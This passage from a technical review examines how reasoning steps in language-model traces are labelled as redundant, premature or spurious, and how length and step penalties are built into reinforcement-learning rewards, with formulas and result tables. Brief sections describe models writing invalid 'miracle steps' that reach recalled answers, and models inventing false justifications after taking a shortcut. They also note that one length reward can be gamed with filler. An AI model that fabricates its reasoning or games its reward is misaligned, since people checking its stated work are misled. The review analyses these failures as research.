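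*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) measures the relevance of each reasoning step by how much attention it receives from the final answer. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. Irrelevant steps received little attention, but so did useful steps whose content the model repeated later, so low attention alone does not show that a step is irrelevant.

### Progress towards the correct answer

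A second approach measures how much each step helps the model to reach the known answer. Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer after k steps. Zhou and colleagues score step k by the change it makes:

gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give credit only for beating the previous best:

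Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − max(ℓ₀, …, ℓₖ₋₁))

Step 5 of the race trace raises the probability of "Dev" from 0.45 to 0.55. This is a gain of 0.20 on the first measure but no gain on the second, because step 3 had already reached 0.55. The second measure prevents a trace from being credited for going wrong and then recovering, but it also gives no credit to the step that recovered.

Li and colleagues found that most steps gained little or nothing, and only 4% gained more than 0.5. The other 96% are not necessarily spurious, because a step can define a variable or set up an equation that becomes useful only several steps later, and the gain then appears at the later step. The measure can also favour invalid reasoning, because a step that states a memorised answer raises the probability more than a careful derivation does.

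Zhou and colleagues tested their two measures by training a 7-billion-parameter model without each in turn. Average accuracy was 81.9% with both measures, 81.3% without the progress measure and 78.3% without the link measure. When they shuffled the link scores among the steps, accuracy was 79.1%, so the benefit seems to depend on giving each step its own score. Each figure comes from one training run, but together they suggest that answer probability alone is a weak label.

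### Repetition, checking and stopping

Repetition is also hard to define, because a useful step often begins by restating something. For example, step 6 returns to the case from step 3 before naming the winner. *CoTJudger* (2026) prompts its judge to look for repeated meaning rather than repeated wording, and to treat a step with a new intermediate result as probably not redundant.

Even when two steps clearly mean the same thing, it is not obvious which to remove. *CoTJudger* marks the later one as the repetition. *Reasoning Denoiser*, which uses traces to detect false answers, would instead delete the earlier one, because it worked better when it kept the latest of several similar steps than when it kept the earliest.

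Steps that check earlier work are even harder to classify. *ATTNPO* (2026) tells its judge model that the final result is correct and that an additional check of correct reasoning is usually redundant. By that standard step 7 is redundant, but only because it found no mistake. If step 6 had contained an error, the same check could have prevented a wrong answer.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, avoid judging individual steps. They cut a correct trace off after its first step, its second step and so on, and each time force the model to answer immediately. If the first correct answer comes after k* of N steps, the redundancy of the trace is

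ρ = 1 − k*/N

For the race trace, k* is 3 and ρ is 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%. In 1,880 correct traces from four open models on two mathematics benchmarks, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median trace needed only its first step.

These figures overstate how much of the text is useless. If a model can answer after one opening step, it could probably have answered with almost no written reasoning, so the measure partly reflects how easy the question was. A lucky guess also counts as the first success, even if the model would answer wrongly after the next step. The result also depends heavily on which model answers from the shortened trace. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, redundancy was about 91% when the model itself gave the forced answer, but 31% to 34% when GPT-4o mini did. In the race trace, the rule would discard step 6, the only step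 that derives the answer.

### Leaving an approach too early

The rules so far mostly favour shorter traces, but underthinking, which means abandoning a promising line of reasoning too early, calls for the opposite correction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied it in DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of QwQ-32B. They used a language model to split each trace wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. Two judge models then read each abandoned approach together with the correct answer and rated whether the approach could have led to that answer. An approach counted as promising if either judge gave it the highest confidence rating.

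The judging method found at least one promising approach in more than 70% of wrong responses. However, in a validation test, it wrongly labelled about 18% of unpromising approaches as promising. The chance of at least one such error grows with the number of unpromising approaches in a response. With ten unpromising approaches and independent errors, it is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. The 70% figure could therefore arise even if genuine underthinking were rare.

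The same errors affect the paper's underthinking score, the share of a wrong response that comes after its first promising approach. In one example, that approach ended at token 411 of 7,681, giving a score of 0.946. A single false positive near the start of a trace would produce a similar score.

*SmartSwitch* (2025) points out that switching approaches is a problem only when it is hasty. Its analysis of underthinking uses a threshold of 100 tokens, which is easy to apply but does not measure whether an approach could have worked. For example, step 2 of the race trace fully refutes its case in far fewer than 100 tokens.

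A measure of abandoned attempts, such as Feng and colleagues' failed-step fraction, flags the steps in an approach the model later dropped. An underthinking rule flags only the decision to drop the approach, and only when it could still have worked. Penalizing the abandoned steps could teach a model to avoid risky approaches, while penalizing the decision to drop an approach could teach it to stay with hopeless ones.

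### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The remaining rule concerns invalid reasoning that happens to produce the right answer. Researchers met this problem well before reasoning models, in semantic parsing, which translates sentences into programs a computer can run. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a parser on examples that included instructions and the scene before and after they were carried out, but not the correct program. A spurious program produces the right final scene without capturing what the instructions mean.

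In their example, the sentence describes a man with a yellow hat who moves to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program finds the person with a yellow hat and moves them to the left of the person in a blue shirt. A spurious program moves the person in a red shirt to position 1. Both produce the same final scene, but the second teaches the parser that "man in the yellow hat" means a person in a red shirt. The researchers found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that gave the right output, almost all of them spurious.

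Guu and colleagues explain why training tends to settle on spurious programs. These programs are often shorter, so an untrained model is more likely to generate them. Training then raises their probability, which favors them further over the correct program. This bias remains even if the model tries every program, because the size of each update depends on the program's current probability. When a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the update, although both earn the same reward. To counter this, they added randomness to the search and spread updates more evenly over all programs with the right output.

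A program has a fixed meaning, so anyone can test it on another scene. If somebody else wears the red shirt, the spurious program moves the wrong person. But labelling programs is still difficult. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 cases in which code earned a reward but failed further tests. Only about 48% of the cases (95% interval 36% to 61%) were wrong code. The others included acceptable code that a faulty test rejected, and runs that timed out.

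Written reasoning is harder to test, so researchers have to read it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward. Four annotators, helped by automated analysis, sorted the flaws in the reasoning into six types.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
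| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by x without ruling out zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after confused work that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
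| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x | 15 |

Some of these are poor targets for a penalty. Testing a few cases is a sensible way to find a pattern, and is a fault only when the model presents the pattern as proved. Miracle steps are a better fit for the term "spurious path", because the written work has no visible connection to the answer. To see where such answers come from, the researchers had the model list 64 candidate answers without any reasoning. The list included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other flaws. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers during its initial training.

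They also tested stronger models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates come from 2025 models and from questions chosen because they tend to elicit flawed reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how often current models reach correct answers this way in ordinary use.

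*FAPO* (2025), using Qwen3-32B as the judge, found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of rollouts that reached the correct answer, across various models. These flawed rollouts were most common early in training and became much rarer later. The paper interprets them as a stepping stone towards sound solutions. If that is right, penalizing them early could remove some of the model's few rewarded attempts.

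*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses "spurious reasoning" in a stricter sense, for cases where a model finds its answer by a shortcut and then makes up a plausible but false justification. This definition depends on how the model arrived at the answer, which a reader may be unable to tell from the text.

### Comparing the labelling tools

Each rule needs a tool that can apply it to thousands of traces. The tools differ in what they need and in the mistakes they make.

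| Tool | What it needs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Switch words such as "alternatively" | Only the text | Treats justified and premature switches alike |
| Text similarity | The text and a threshold | Flags parallel cases, such as steps 3 and 4 of the race trace |
| Judge model | A capable model and written definitions | Gives labels that vary with the judge and the prompt |
| Process reward model | Training data with labelled steps | Accepts steps that are true but irrelevant |
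| Answer probability | The correct answer and access to the model's probabilities | Undervalues preparation and overvalues recalled answers |
| Tracking the state of the solution | A task with formal rules | Cannot handle open-ended reasoning |

Judge models are the most flexible, but they define spurious steps differently. *ChainPrune* (2026) separates valid steps, faulty steps, redundant steps and reflection that fails to correct anything. *ATTNPO* counts an erroneous step as redundant if it makes no progress. The judge in *ChainPrune* is given at most three steps before and after the one it labels, so it can easily miss that a step repeats something much earlier.

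The choice of judge matters as much as the prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared the links two models identified between reasoning steps with the majority view of three stronger models. Qwen3-32B nearly always returned a well-formed set of links, but its labels matched the majority only 41.9% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched it 77.0% of the time. That is close to the limit of what this test can measure, because the three stronger models agreed with each other in only 75% to 85% of cases. *FAPO* used Qwen3-32B for its estimate of flawed reasoning. Although that labelling task is different, this result is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

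Asking a judge several times can reduce random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) had a model check each trace three times and recorded whether any, most or all of the checks passed. If a judge accepts a bad trace 20% of the time and its errors are independent, requiring all three checks to pass lowers the rate to 0.8%. But a judge that consistently mistakes a certain kind of flawed argument for a valid one will accept it all three times.

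A process reward model is a model trained specifically to score the soundness of each step. A common source of training data, PRM800K, stops labelling a trace at its first error, so it contains no examples of later recovery. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, add recovery by estimating two probabilities for every step: α, that the step breaks sound reasoning, and β, that it repairs unsound reasoning. If v is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error, then

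vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)βₜ

If the reasoning is certainly sound and the next step has an α of 0.9, v falls to 0.1. If the following step corrects the error, with a β of 0.8 and an α of 0.1, v rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.81. This method handles mistakes that the model later corrects well, but a true remark about the effect of rain on runners would leave v almost unchanged.

### How ARBOR tracks the solution

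Whether a switch is premature depends on what the model has already established, which the wording of a single step rarely shows. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore uses a three-stage system that rebuilds the state of the solution after every step.

First, a language model parses each step to identify its operation and the fact or hypothesis it concerns. The seven operations are deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying something, rejecting something, committing to an answer, restating a result and adding no content. In the race trace, "suppose Ana came second" is an assumption and "Then Ben came third" is a derivation. The parser also rewrites different wordings of the same fact in one standard form so that later stages can detect repetition.

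Second, an ordinary program with fixed rules updates a tree. Each assumption opens a branch, each derivation adds a node to a branch, and each rejection closes a branch. Every node holds the partial solution up to that point. Because the tasks have formal rules, the program can also check whether a new result follows from the partial solution and whether a correct solution is still reachable from it.

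Third, the system compares each step with the tree built from the earlier steps. It checks for 11 types of failure in three groups: repetition, underthinking and deductions that the established results do not support. In the race trace, the switch from step 2 to step 3 is justified because it leaves a branch with no solution. Step 4 leaves a branch that contains the solution, so that switch is premature even though the model later returns. Step 8 is a redundant check. The digression in step 1 would not count as a failure, because none of the 11 types covers irrelevance.

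The researchers applied ARBOR to 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B on logic grids, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Four language researchers then reviewed samples of the flagged steps. Precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the reviewers confirmed, and recall is the share of all confirmed steps in the sample that the method flagged.

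| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| Repetition | Repeated word sequences | 49% | 31% |
| Repetition | Text similarity | 62% | 45% |
| Underthinking | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| Underthinking | Switch words | 27% | 62% |
| Continuing after the answer | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| Continuing after the answer | Similarity to text before the answer | 11% | 13% |
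| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Unsupported deduction | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| Unsupported deduction | Low confidence in the tokens | 11% | 11% |

ARBOR did far better than the alternatives at finding unsupported deductions and unnecessary work after the answer. In one trace, a process reward model missed a step that contradicted an earlier assumption and instead flagged the step that correctly withdrew the assumption. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, since ARBOR can calculate the truth about each puzzle and the process reward model was built for mathematics.

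The underthinking result is much weaker. Reviewers confirmed 14 of 44 decided cases for ARBOR and 12 of 44 for switch words, a difference too small to show that either method is better. A penalty based on either method would mostly fall on steps that the reviewers did not consider premature switches. For repetition, text similarity was about as precise as ARBOR and found more cases. The reviewers also defined repetition more broadly than ARBOR does. In a follow-up, one reviewer counted 16 of 25 restatements of the model's own results as repetition, but only 5 of 20 restatements of the puzzle.

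A separate analysis of every step that contained a switch word found that in half of them, the model was leaving a branch from which it could no longer reach a correct solution. A penalty on such words would therefore discourage much justified backtracking. Only about 3% of the steps with a switch word met ARBOR's full definition of abandoning a hypothesis or subgoal, and only a quarter of all the steps that met the definition contained a switch word.

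The types of failure also seem to differ in how much harm they do. Among traces of the same length on the same task, the odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high when a trace contained a derivation that did not follow from earlier results. Abandoning a workable branch had almost no association with wrong answers, but the model typically spent 21% of its tokens elsewhere before returning. Repeated derivations and checks each took up only about 1% of tokens. On these puzzles, abandoning workable branches therefore mostly wastes tokens, and unsupported deductions are the more promising target for improving accuracy.

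Li and colleagues have not tested whether training on these labels improves a model. They tuned the parser to the Qwen3 family. The method also requires a finite problem whose rules a program can check, which excludes mathematical proofs and most open-ended work, so ARBOR cannot simply replace the labels used in mathematics training.

### Labels that depend on hindsight

The relevance of a step is often clear only once the search has finished. In the race trace, step 2 became a dead end and step 3 led to the solution, but when the model wrote them there was no obvious reason to prefer one starting assumption to the other, so trying Ana in first place was not a mistake.

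Most of the labelling methods use information that the model lacked when it wrote the step. Answer probability and forced stopping require the correct answer, dependency links require the rest of the trace, and ARBOR calculates which branches contain a solution. Training can use this information because updates happen after the rollout ends. But if nothing in the puzzle favoured one assumption over another, penalising the model for choosing the wrong one punishes bad luck and may also discourage it from testing assumptions at all.

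A fairer target would be a step that the model could have recognised as a mistake at the time. ARBOR offers some evidence that such steps exist. It used only the state of the tree before each step to train a classifier to separate real failures from similar steps where the same failure could have occurred but did not. In the 24 Game, given one premature switch and one comparable step that was not a premature switch, the classifier ranked the switch as more likely to be the failure 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful clue was whether the model had checked its current result before moving on. The classifier did worse on the logic grids and planning problems, so this clue may not be available for every kind of task.

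## Putting a penalty in the reinforcement learning reward

The simplest penalty counts tokens and needs no step labels. It reliably shortens traces, but it penalises a digression and a derivation of the same length equally. Finer penalties assign different credit to different parts of a trace, which requires extra information, such as the model's changing confidence in the correct answer or a second model's judgement of each step.

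### Penalties on the length of the whole trace

Three designs are common, and Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained the same models with all three to compare their effects on faithfulness. The bluntest is a hard budget. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut off every rollout at L tokens before checking its answer, so the reward is

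R = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a correct response of 3,900 tokens receives the full reward and a correct response of 4,100 tokens receives none. The reward does not favor shorter responses among those that fit the budget.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead write a target length into each prompt and penalise any departure from it. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n the length of the response and n* the target. The reward is

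R = c − α |n* − n|

With α set to 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. During training the target varies at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and afterwards the user can choose it.

A third design compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, calculate a length score from the shortest and longest rollouts in the group:

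b = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

A correct rollout receives c + βb, where b is the length score and β is its weight. A wrong rollout receives the length score only when that score is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. Du and colleagues start training without the length score and add it later.

The table applies the three formulas to four invented rollouts.

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Budget of 4,000 | Target of 2,000 | Relative to the group, β = 1 |
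|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | Right | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| B | 3,000 | Right | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| C | 5,000 | Right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| D | 1,000 | Wrong | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

Each formula has its own side effect. The hard budget gives rollout C the same reward as a wrong answer. The group-relative score always spans the full range from 0.5 to −0.5, whether the shortest and longest rollouts differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. The target can even reward padding: if the prompt asks for 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores only 0.10, and the same answer with 3,000 tokens of filler scores 1.00. Aggarwal and Welleck accept this as the price of exact control. They also train a second version that treats the target as a maximum:

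R = c × clip(α(n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the target earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more.

All three designs can make traces much shorter. Hou and colleagues lowered their budget in three rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, and tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks without enforcing the budget.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
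|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The model in the first row gave shorter responses without losing accuracy, but it had learned only by imitating another model's traces, and ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have improved it. DeepScaleR is the same model after such training, and it starts almost nine points higher. The other two models had already been through reinforcement learning, so they are a better test of how the budget affects accuracy, and both became less accurate. QwQ-32B lost 6.3 points on the 2024 AIME but only 1.3 on MATH-500, an easier benchmark. Part of the loss came from a choice by Hou and colleagues, who picked the version with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than a tenth of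 their accuracy on a validation set.

The target-length model stayed within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics but missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. The version given an exact length scored about one point below the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without length targets, and the version given a maximum length matched that model's score.

### What a length penalty can distinguish

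Each of these rewards applies to the whole rollout, so every token in it still gets the same advantage. The penalty therefore falls equally on sound reasoning and needless elaboration, a problem that *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) calls "credit confounding".

The outcome reward discourages a model from dropping necessary derivations, because it gets more answers wrong without them. Over many rollouts, training should keep any step that raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty on its tokens. In the target-length formula, a 200-token step beyond the target incurs a penalty of 200 × 0.0003, or 0.06. Training will therefore tend to remove a check of that length if it saves the answer in only 5% of attempts. A 20-token digression incurs a penalty of only 0.006, so it may well survive. A length penalty in effect subtracts some reward for each token,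 and training can separate digressions from derivations only slowly, by comparing many rollouts with and without them.

The penalty's effect also depends on how it is combined with the reward for correctness. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), which introduces a method called JET, compared giving a length reward only to correct answers with giving it to all answers. Rewarding only correct answers led to higher accuracy and shorter responses. When wrong answers could also earn the length reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one received similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers.

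*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often lowers performance, and attributes this to two flaws. Wrong answers carry no length penalty, so they distort the group average that GRPO compares correct answers with. A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the question.

When a model always solves a question, length alone determines the GRPO update, and a small coefficient does not make the length penalty gentle. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all four rollouts are correct and a mild penalty subtracts 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 from their rewards. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty ten times as large gives exactly the same advantages, because the division cancels its size.

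In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) relax the length penalty on hard questions. Their penalty starts in a buffer before the maximum length and grows linearly to 1 at the maximum. For a correct rollout, they multiply it by the question's solve rate, the share of its rollouts that were correct. A correct rollout that ends halfway through the buffer loses 0.5 if every rollout was correct, but only about 0.06 if one in eight was. After training, their 15-billion-parameter model wrote traces 30% to 50% shorter and improved on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. This was the model's first reinforcement learning, so the accuracy gain can't be credited to the penalty.

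Adjusting for difficulty changes how much text the model can write before the penalty applies, but not which text is penalized. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* is a little more selective. It adds a penalty only at tokens where the model was uncertain, only in correct rollouts, and only in the part that runs past the length of an efficient correct rollout for the same question. This spares the early reasoning, but it assumes that the surplus text comes last, and a trace can instead open with irrelevant text, such as a discussion of packing habits in 1987.

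### How SWAP spreads the penalty over steps

Li and colleagues' method, Step-wise Adaptive Penalization (SWAP), bases a step-level penalty on their measure of progress towards the correct answer.

SWAP splits the trace into at most 25 steps of about 350 tokens each, moving each cut to the next line break. After each step k, it calculates ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. This gives the two measures from the race example: gₖ, the change in ℓₖ since the previous step, and Δₖ, the improvement on the previous best, or zero if there is none.

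Next, SWAP sets a target length L* for the question, equal to the median length of the correct rollouts in the group. Harder questions usually need longer correct answers, so they get a longer target automatically. A rollout of length L that exceeds the target incurs a total penalty of

P = λ (L − L*) / L*

with λ set to 1. About half the correct rollouts always exceed their own median, and the median falls as the model learns to write less. The target therefore never stops moving, and only the rewards for correctness and progress keep the model from shortening its traces indefinitely.

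SWAP then divides the penalty among the steps. Each step's share wₖ is proportional to exp(−gₖ/τ), where τ controls how sharply the shares differ, and the shares add up to 1. Steps that gain little take most of the penalty. The reward for a step is

rₖ = Δₖ − P wₖ

As an invented example, suppose a model answers the pencil question correctly in four steps of 350 tokens each, 1,400 in all, and the median correct rollout has 1,000 tokens. The total penalty is 400/1,000, or 0.4. Suppose also that the log-probability of "84" starts at −2.0 and that τ is 1.

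| Step | Content | ℓₖ | gₖ | Δₖ | Share of penalty | Penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How shops packed pencils in 1987 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 41% | 0.165 | −0.165 |
| 2 | Sets up 7 boxes of 12 | −1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.067 | 0.433 |
| 3 | Multiplies and gets 84 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8% | 0.033 | 1.367 |
| 4 | Repeats the multiplication | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 34% | 0.135 | −0.135 |

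The digression and the repetition take three quarters of the penalty between them. A whole-trace penalty would have charged all four steps equally.

The step rewards still have to become advantages for tokens. SWAP standardises them, using the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards across the correct rollouts for the question. It then gives each token the sum of the standardised rewards of the steps that end after it, and scales the result so that its average size within the trace is 1. If A_out is the ordinary GRPO advantage and A_step is this step-level term, the final advantage of a token is

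A = β A_out + θ c A_step

Li and colleagues set β to 1 and θ to 0.3. Because c is zero for a wrong answer, the step-level term applies only to correct traces. This avoids adding noisy step rewards to incorrect traces, where a rise in the probability of the correct answer is harder to interpret.

Suppose A_out is +1 in the pencil example, and the step rewards across the group have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The tokens in steps 1 to 4 then get advantages of 0.92, 1.36, 1.34 and 0.58. The advantage for the repeated multiplication in step 4 is well below A_out, but the advantage for the opening digression in step 1 is only slightly below it, because its tokens also get credit for the useful steps that follow. SWAP therefore reduces credit more for surplus text after the solution than for a digression before it.

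All four advantages are still positive, so training on this rollout makes even the repetition more probable, though less so than the useful steps. If every rollout for the question were correct, A_out would be zero, and the repetition would get an advantage of −0.42 and the digression −0.08.

### SWAP's results

Li and colleagues trained on 40,000 mathematics problems and tested on four benchmarks in mathematics, one in science and one in coding. The table compares SWAP with methods that mainly reward or limit length. Laser-D and Laser-DE are versions of a length reward that adapts to question difficulty.

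| Starting model | Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | No further training | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| | ThinkPrune | 42.2% | 5,810 |
| | JET | 44.9% | 7,457 |
| | Laser-D | 44.0% | 6,201 |
| | Laser-DE | 44.5% | 6,535 |
| | SWAP | 46.5% | 4,367 |
| 7 billion parameters | No further training | 57.8% | 11,733 |
| | L1, exact target | 53.7% | 4,855 |
| | L1, maximum | 54.3% | 4,897 |
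| | Laser-D | 58.8% | 7,565 |
| | Laser-DE | 58.5% | 7,199 |
| | SWAP | 59.5% | 5,872 |

SWAP has the best average accuracy at both model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, it leads Laser-D by less than a point. The L1 models write shorter responses at that size, but their accuracy is more than three points below the starting model's. On coding, SWAP scores slightly lower than the starting 7-billion-parameter model, at 30.9% against 31.5%.

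A second experiment is more informative about the penalty because it changes one part of the objective at a time and keeps the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Objective | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward with a whole-trace length penalty | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Outcome and progress rewards, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same rewards, penalty spread evenly over steps | 46.3% | 5,499 |
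| The same rewards, penalty concentrated on low-gain steps | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Most of the accuracy comes from rewarding progress. Concentrating the penalty on low-gain steps instead of spreading it evenly adds 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, but it removes another fifth of the tokens. The experiment supports targeting the penalty to reduce token use, but provides little evidence about whether targeting prevents wrong answers.

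The same pattern holds for a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which Li and colleagues also trained with plain GRPO. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 75.9% before training, 77.4% with GRPO and 77.6% with SWAP. Average length fell from 8,325 tokens to 6,975 with GRPO and 4,324 with SWAP.

These results depend on moderate settings. Values of θ above about 0.4 reduced accuracy, mainly on the AIME. Cutting the trace into single sentences lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5% to 79.3%. Short steps rarely show progress on their own, so the method penalized fragments of useful reasoning.

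### Testing the progress signal

To test whether the signal identifies useful steps, Li and colleagues took 570 correct traces, deleted one late step from each and had the model continue. They compared steps of similar length and position, a control that the deletion experiment by Feng and colleagues lacked. Deleting a high-gain step lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points (95% interval 7.5 to 15.9), a random step by 5.5, and a low-gain step by 1.3 (0 to 3.0). These results show that most low-gain steps near the end of a trace can be deleted with little effect on accuracy once the earlier reasoning is in place.

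Low-gain steps look more valuable in a second test, which compared the model's success rate just before and just after each step. Where the model succeeded in fewer than a quarter of attempts, a high-gain step raised the success rate by 29 percentage points and a low-gain step raised it by 14. Where the rate was already between 50% and 75%, a low-gain step added nothing. Some of the 14-point gain may be a statistical artefact, because every trace in the sample ended correctly and a success rate that is low by chance tends to be higher when measured again. But if part of the effect is real, the penalty discourages steps that help when the model usually fails.

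Steps that rule something out are especially likely to score low. Suppose the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, perhaps because it has guessed well. A careful step that eliminates every alternative can raise the log-probability by at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while the guess may have had a gain of 2. In the race puzzle, trying Ana in third place lowers the probability of "Dev" until the model finds the contradiction. Steps with lower gains receive a larger share of the penalty, so the step that started the detour would be penalized more than a mere repetition. The step that refutes it receives a smaller share because its gₖ is positive, though its Δₖ is still zero.

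Du and colleagues raised a related objection to step-by-step credit in general. A step that contains a mistake scores poorly on any accurate measure of progress, but exploring it in training can teach the model to notice the mistake and recover. They therefore preferred to judge the whole trace by its outcome. SWAP keeps the outcome reward as the larger term, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

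The signal also needs a known answer. Li and colleagues use the final answer for mathematics and the correct option for multiple-choice questions. A coding problem has no single correct program, so they suggest substitutes such as the expected output or whether tests pass. They leave open-ended questions outside the method's scope.

### Credit based on the answers a trace states

A reasoning trace often contains an answer, then more reasoning, then another answer. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) use these interim answers to assign credit without calculating any probabilities. Their method, DASH, searches the trace for phrases such as "the answer is" and splits it at each answer. Segments get positive credit if they end in a correct answer and negative credit if they end in a wrong one.

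Two further rules deal with models that reach the answer and fail to stop. Credit for confirming a correct answer decays: if k confirmed segments come directly before this one, its credit is multiplied by

d = max(γᵏ, γ_min)

When γ is 0.5, the first confirmation gets full credit, the second gets half and the third gets a quarter, and the fraction never falls below γ_min. A wrong answer between confirmations resets the count.

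The penalty for a segment that leads to a wrong answer grows along the segment. At a fraction x of the way through, the multiplier is

w = 1 + αx, up to a maximum of 3

Lee and colleagues set α to 3, so the penalty is twice its starting value a third of the way through and three times that value at two thirds. The text before the first stated answer gets a small positive credit if the trace reaches the correct answer and later abandons it, because the mistake comes afterwards. If the trace never reaches the correct answer, that text gets no update.

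DASH also gives an abandoned correct answer part of the outcome reward:

R = R_wrong + δ (1 − tokens after the drift / total tokens)

If δ is 0.5 and a 1,000-token trace departs from the correct answer after 400 tokens, the bonus is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. An earlier departure gives a smaller bonus, so the failed traces that score highest have a long correct opening followed by a short lapse.

Lee and colleagues tested the method mainly on a 4-billion-parameter model and four mathematics benchmarks. DR-GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation or by each response's length.

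| Training | Average accuracy | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers | 56.9% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% | 47.2% |
| DR-GRPO | 58.1% | 50.3% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 59.5% | 47.5% |

The gains are modest and uneven. Adding DASH to DR-GRPO raised the average by 1.3 points but lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2.8, although Lee and colleagues claim the best accuracy on that test in their conclusion. The best average came from a version without the growing penalty, which they switch off for DR-GRPO because it already favours shorter correct traces.

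With ordinary GRPO, removing the growing penalty lowered the average by 2.2 points and removing the decay lowered it by 0.7. Both drops are larger than the 0.5 points that the whole method added to GRPO, so single runs like these are weak evidence about any one component. Results are more encouraging on two other models, where DASH added 1.5 points to GRPO at 7 billion parameters and 4.1 at 14 billion.

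DASH's responses were no shorter than DR-GRPO's, but their content changed. Phrases announcing a new approach fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while phrases pointing out a contradiction rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a shift from wandering to deliberate correction. However, the count of new approaches includes "alternatively", which often marked a justified switch in ARBOR's analysis, so some of the lost switches may have been useful.

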